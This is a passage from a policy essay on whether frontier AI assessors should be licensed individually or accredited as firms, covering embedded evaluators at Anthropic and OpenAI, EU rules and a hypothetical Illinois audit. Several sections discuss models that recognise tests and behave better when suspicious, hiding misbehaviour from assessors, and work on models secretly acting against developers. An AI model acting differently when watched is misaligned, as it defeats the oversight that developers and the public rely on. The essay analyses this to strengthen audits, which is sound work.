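One person also can't answer for an organisation's security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An accreditor could check that METR had fixed the weaknesses, while a board that licensed its staff individually would have no obvious reason to do so.

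### Assessors inside the companies

Some assessors have recently begun working inside developers as "embedded assessors", with some of the access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late for some risks. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo adds that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in this kind of work, but its argument about timing is sound.

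Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article that quotes the rules, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

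Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. To avoid conflicts of interest, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

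The first major report showed how much even narrow categories can cover. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but still have to rely on METR's judgement of it.

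METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of their terms, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

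| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
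| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |

OpenAI's rules are stricter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

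Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

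Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

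A credential wouldn't give these assessors more access. But if a law gave accredited firms or licensed leads a right to see certain records, a developer would no longer decide what each assessor could see. Such a right would be easier to write for a firm, which can guarantee secure storage and replace someone who leaves.

### Who is being trusted

The public is mostly being asked to trust organisations. METR publishes these reports in its own name, and the announcements name METR, Apollo and Transluce as the assessors. A reader can see from METR's earlier work that it has criticised a developer before.

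The developers look more closely at the individuals. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. It has good reason to check people who will see unreleased models, but the company under assessment can also keep out an individual it doesn't like, and outsiders might never learn why. An independent licensing board could screen each assessor once on behalf of all developers, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration now approves the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf.

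Some conflicts of interest are personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that some would probably fail an accountant's independence rules. An auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside. A licensing code could require each assessor to disclose such ties. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Only the organisation can change that, so an accreditor would have to address it.

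Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October rules against vetoing reports partly address this, but the arrangement is still voluntary. Neither licensing assessors nor accrediting firms would solve that problem unless the law also required the assessment.

Other conflicts of interest belong to the firm. According to press reports cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. While such a sale was possible, Goodfire would have had a very strong reason to please OpenAI, even if all its researchers had spotless personal records. An accreditor could require a firm to disclose takeover talks with a client and pause its assessments until the talks end.

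Anthropic is also using Accenture, the consulting group. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be under 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but it could be a large share of the income of Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work. An accreditor that limits how much a firm can earn from one client would need to apply the limit to the unit doing the assessment as well as the whole group.

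Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests relying less on anyone's reputation. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still too immature for clean "verification", so assessors should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside experts could then judge both the danger and the assessors, and it would be harder for a developer to hire a friendly assessor without being caught.

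This is a good argument against giving too much weight to either credential, but it applies only to evidence the developer lets the assessor publish. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's November report, so outside scientists couldn't check METR's reasoning as Cotra recommends. The more a developer redacts, the more it matters who saw the original and whether anyone independent has checked their competence to interpret it.

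### Standards for evaluators in Europe and the AI Evaluator Forum

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation. It applies to a single engagement, whereas a licence or accreditation stays with its holder from one job to the next. This is useful because the same team could have unrestricted access at one developer and very little at another.

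Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. It will also report what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. An accreditor could require a statement like this in every report, although good working conditions don't make an assessor competent. A licensing board could discipline a lead assessor who left out an important refusal.

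The European Union has said more about competence. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
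- having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation for that risk
- three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field

Experience designing evaluations is probably the most informative of these, because it is closest to the work. Short and colleagues' factory study found no detectable benefit from graduate degrees, although formal education may matter more in virology than in factory inspection.

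Under the code, developers should also use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. An individual could meet the first two requirements, but the third normally takes an organisation. A developer that can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. With so few evaluators available, this exception could matter a great deal. Developers decide for themselves who is qualified, and the code doesn't set up a register.

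Under the AI Act, the EU takes advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the European Commission selects for their individual expertise. They must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. The panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across Europe. The Commission can also appoint experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

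This is probably the closest thing in frontier AI to an official appointment of individual assessors. It isn't a licence, because people outside the panel can still do evaluations. The arrangement suits advice and alerts, since a virologist who isn't worried about an employer's client can speak more freely. For a full evaluation, though, the Commission would have to give those experts engineers, computing power and a secure place to work, which would mean building something very like an assessment firm inside the government.

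### Syllabuses and accreditation scopes

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how this affects the models' behaviour. An assessor who learned to catch misbehaviour with one kind of test may therefore need a different method for the next model.

A suspicious model doesn't necessarily behave better, but a simple example shows what could happen if it does. Let *a* be the share of tests in which the model suspects something, and let *b* be how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, the test will find a rate of

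(1 − *a*) × *b*

Suppose *b*, the rate at which the model misbehaves in tests it doesn't suspect, is 5%. If it suspects 90% of tests and behaves well in those, assessors will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of all tests. They would need about 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 59 if the model suspected none of them. An assessor who signed a reassuring report after 200 clean tests could have fully followed last year's good practice.

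Adding this to a licensing exam would take time. Suppose a licensing board revises its syllabus once a year and takes six months to write and check each revision. Candidates would then study material between six and 18 months old. If they retake the exam every five years, the average licence holder sat it two and a half years ago, so the material it covered is about three and a half years old. In December 2026, the average assessor's syllabus would date from mid-2023, about three months after GPT-4 was released.

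Continuing education would help, as it does for actuaries. The licensing board could also test candidates on the general problem instead of the current technique. For example, it might give a candidate two sets of transcripts, one from tests and one from real use, and ask why the model behaved differently in each. The board would still need examiners who knew which explanations were plausible for the latest models.

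An accreditation scope can change faster. If the scope is flexible, a laboratory can change a method first and tell the accreditor later. If the accreditor learns of new methods only at yearly visits, it will find out about six months late on average. Until then, the laboratory would be using current methods that nobody outside had checked. A better rule would require the laboratory to send the accreditor each major new method with its first results, and let the accreditor ask for a demonstration within a few weeks.

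Scopes could also reflect how deep an assessment goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice, and the second involves more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. They think the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An accreditor might approve a firm for the first level while the firm built the staff and security for the second. A personal licence could have matching endorsements, but the levels differ mostly in access and resources, which the firm and the developer control.

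Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. Keeping tests repeatable is mainly a job for firms, because someone has to preserve the tests, tools and settings after the people who used them have moved on.

Audit reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding. For instance, a report might apply only until the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Someone would have to watch for such changes after the audit, and a firm is much more likely to be able to do this than a lead assessor who has moved on to other work. A licensed lead could still be responsible for writing the conditions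 clearly enough that others would know when the conclusion had expired.

### Answering for an AI agent

Assessors increasingly use AI agents to read transcripts, write tests and look for patterns, because a frontier evaluation can produce more text than a team could read. An agent can't lose a livelihood or pay damages, so licensing it would have no deterrent effect, and a person or firm has to answer for the agent's work.

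*Audit tools of the trade* found that results can depend heavily on which model does the auditing, so a firm that switched models could reach a different conclusion about the same system. An auditing agent may be good at checking whether a log is complete, but a person should decide whether a team has tested enough, because that is a harder judgement.

The simplest licensing rule would treat an agent like an unlicensed junior. The lead would have to write or approve its instructions, know its weaknesses, and personally check a sample of its work. The sample has to be reasonably large. If an agent clears 40,000 transcripts and a person rereads 300 without finding a problem, then at the 95% confidence level, up to 1% of the whole set, or 400 transcripts, could still contain a problem.

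An accreditor would treat the agent more like a laboratory instrument. The firm would test it on transcripts with known problems, record how many it missed, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the model under assessment changed. The firm would also keep a record of the agent's instructions. Cotra mentions that METR published an appendix on its methods in the Hugging Face case but not its prompts. An inspector should be able to read the prompts, even if the firm has good reasons to keep them from the public, because a badly worded prompt can spoil every result that depends on it.

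### The first Illinois audit of one developer

The following example takes one developer, due for its first Illinois audit in 2028, through a personal licence, firm accreditation and both. Every detail below the level of the Act is invented:

- Illinois has added the relevant credential to its present law. A licensing board or an accreditor, or both, can read the full audit file.
- Thirty people hold a licence to lead audits. Ten of them own shares in the developer or recently worked for it.
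- Six firms are accredited. Two have recently advised the developer. The other four employ 14 licence holders, four of whom have conflicts of their own.
- The developer's framework promises to repeat its biology tests after any significant change to a model. It also promises to review any hacking test in which the model remarks that it is probably being tested.
- The developer broke both promises. It retrained a model after the biology tests and released it without repeating them. The model also made such remarks in 600 of 2,000 hacking tests, and nobody reviewed them.
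- The audit team finds the first problem and misses the second.

| | Personal licence only | Firm accreditation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | 20 people, working at any firm | Four firms | Ten people at four firms |
| Who signs | A licensed lead | A lead the firm considers competent | A licensed lead, after the firm's reviewer has checked the file |
| Who decides if the developer objects | The lead, unless the firm finds another licence holder | The firm's reviewer | The reviewer and a licensed lead must agree |
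| Who faces a sanction for the missed fault | The lead | The firm | The lead, the firm or both |

If the rules require only a personal licence, the developer has the widest choice. It could pick a respected lead at a three-person firm that has no secure office and borrows a biologist for a week. If the rules require only accreditation, the developer knows the firm has proper facilities, but the firm could assign a lead who has never run a frontier assessment. Requiring both rules out these options and leaves ten people to choose from. If most of them are busy with other developers, the audit could be late.

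The developer objects to the finding about the biology tests. It argues that the framework didn't require repeating them because the retraining was minor, and mentions that it will soon choose next year's auditor.

A licensed lead at the small firm can refuse to change the report. But the firm may depend on this client, and could give the job to another licence holder who thinks the change is minor. The state might never hear about the disagreement unless the law requires developers and firms to report a change of lead, as property insurers must when they replace an actuary.

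At an accredited firm, a reviewer from outside the team hears the lead's objection and can ask a second biologist how much the retraining mattered. This procedure is better if the lead was wrong. But the reviewer may be tempted to dismiss even a valid objection as immaterial to keep the client, and the firm can ask any employee it considers competent to sign.

When the law requires both credentials, the reviewer can still disagree, but the firm needs a licensed person's signature on the softer version. That person will know that both a board and an accreditor can read the original draft. The argument could take weeks, and the public would presumably hear nothing in the meantime, because the Act's 30-day deadline for publishing a summary starts when the developer receives the report. A deadline for settling objections would help. If the two sides still disagreed by then, the report would include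 both views.

In this case the lead stands firm, and the report describes the missing biology tests as a material deviation. Investigators discover the second problem in 2029, after criminals use the model in a serious attack. The audit team had used an AI agent to read the hacking transcripts. The firm's standard prompt was to look for failed tasks and didn't mention remarks about being tested. Nobody on the team read any of the transcripts. Since the remarks appeared in 30% of them, someone who read ten at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one.

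The licensing board could suspend the lead for signing without this basic check. But if the law provides only for licences, the board can't make the firm change its prompt, and the firm's next audit could have the same fault. An accreditor could make the firm correct the prompt and recheck every report that relied on it. It could also suspend the firm, but would probably hesitate because only six firms are accredited. If the law provides only for accreditation, the lead could move to another firm and keep signing without reading transcripts.

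A licensing body and an accrediting body together would cover both the prompt and the lead assessor who trusted it, but each might wait for the other to act. The lead would blame the firm for approving the prompt, and the firm would blame the lead for not checking the results. Illinois could settle this before the first audit by making the firm responsible for testing its agents and their standard prompts, and the lead responsible for reading a sample of the transcripts before signing.
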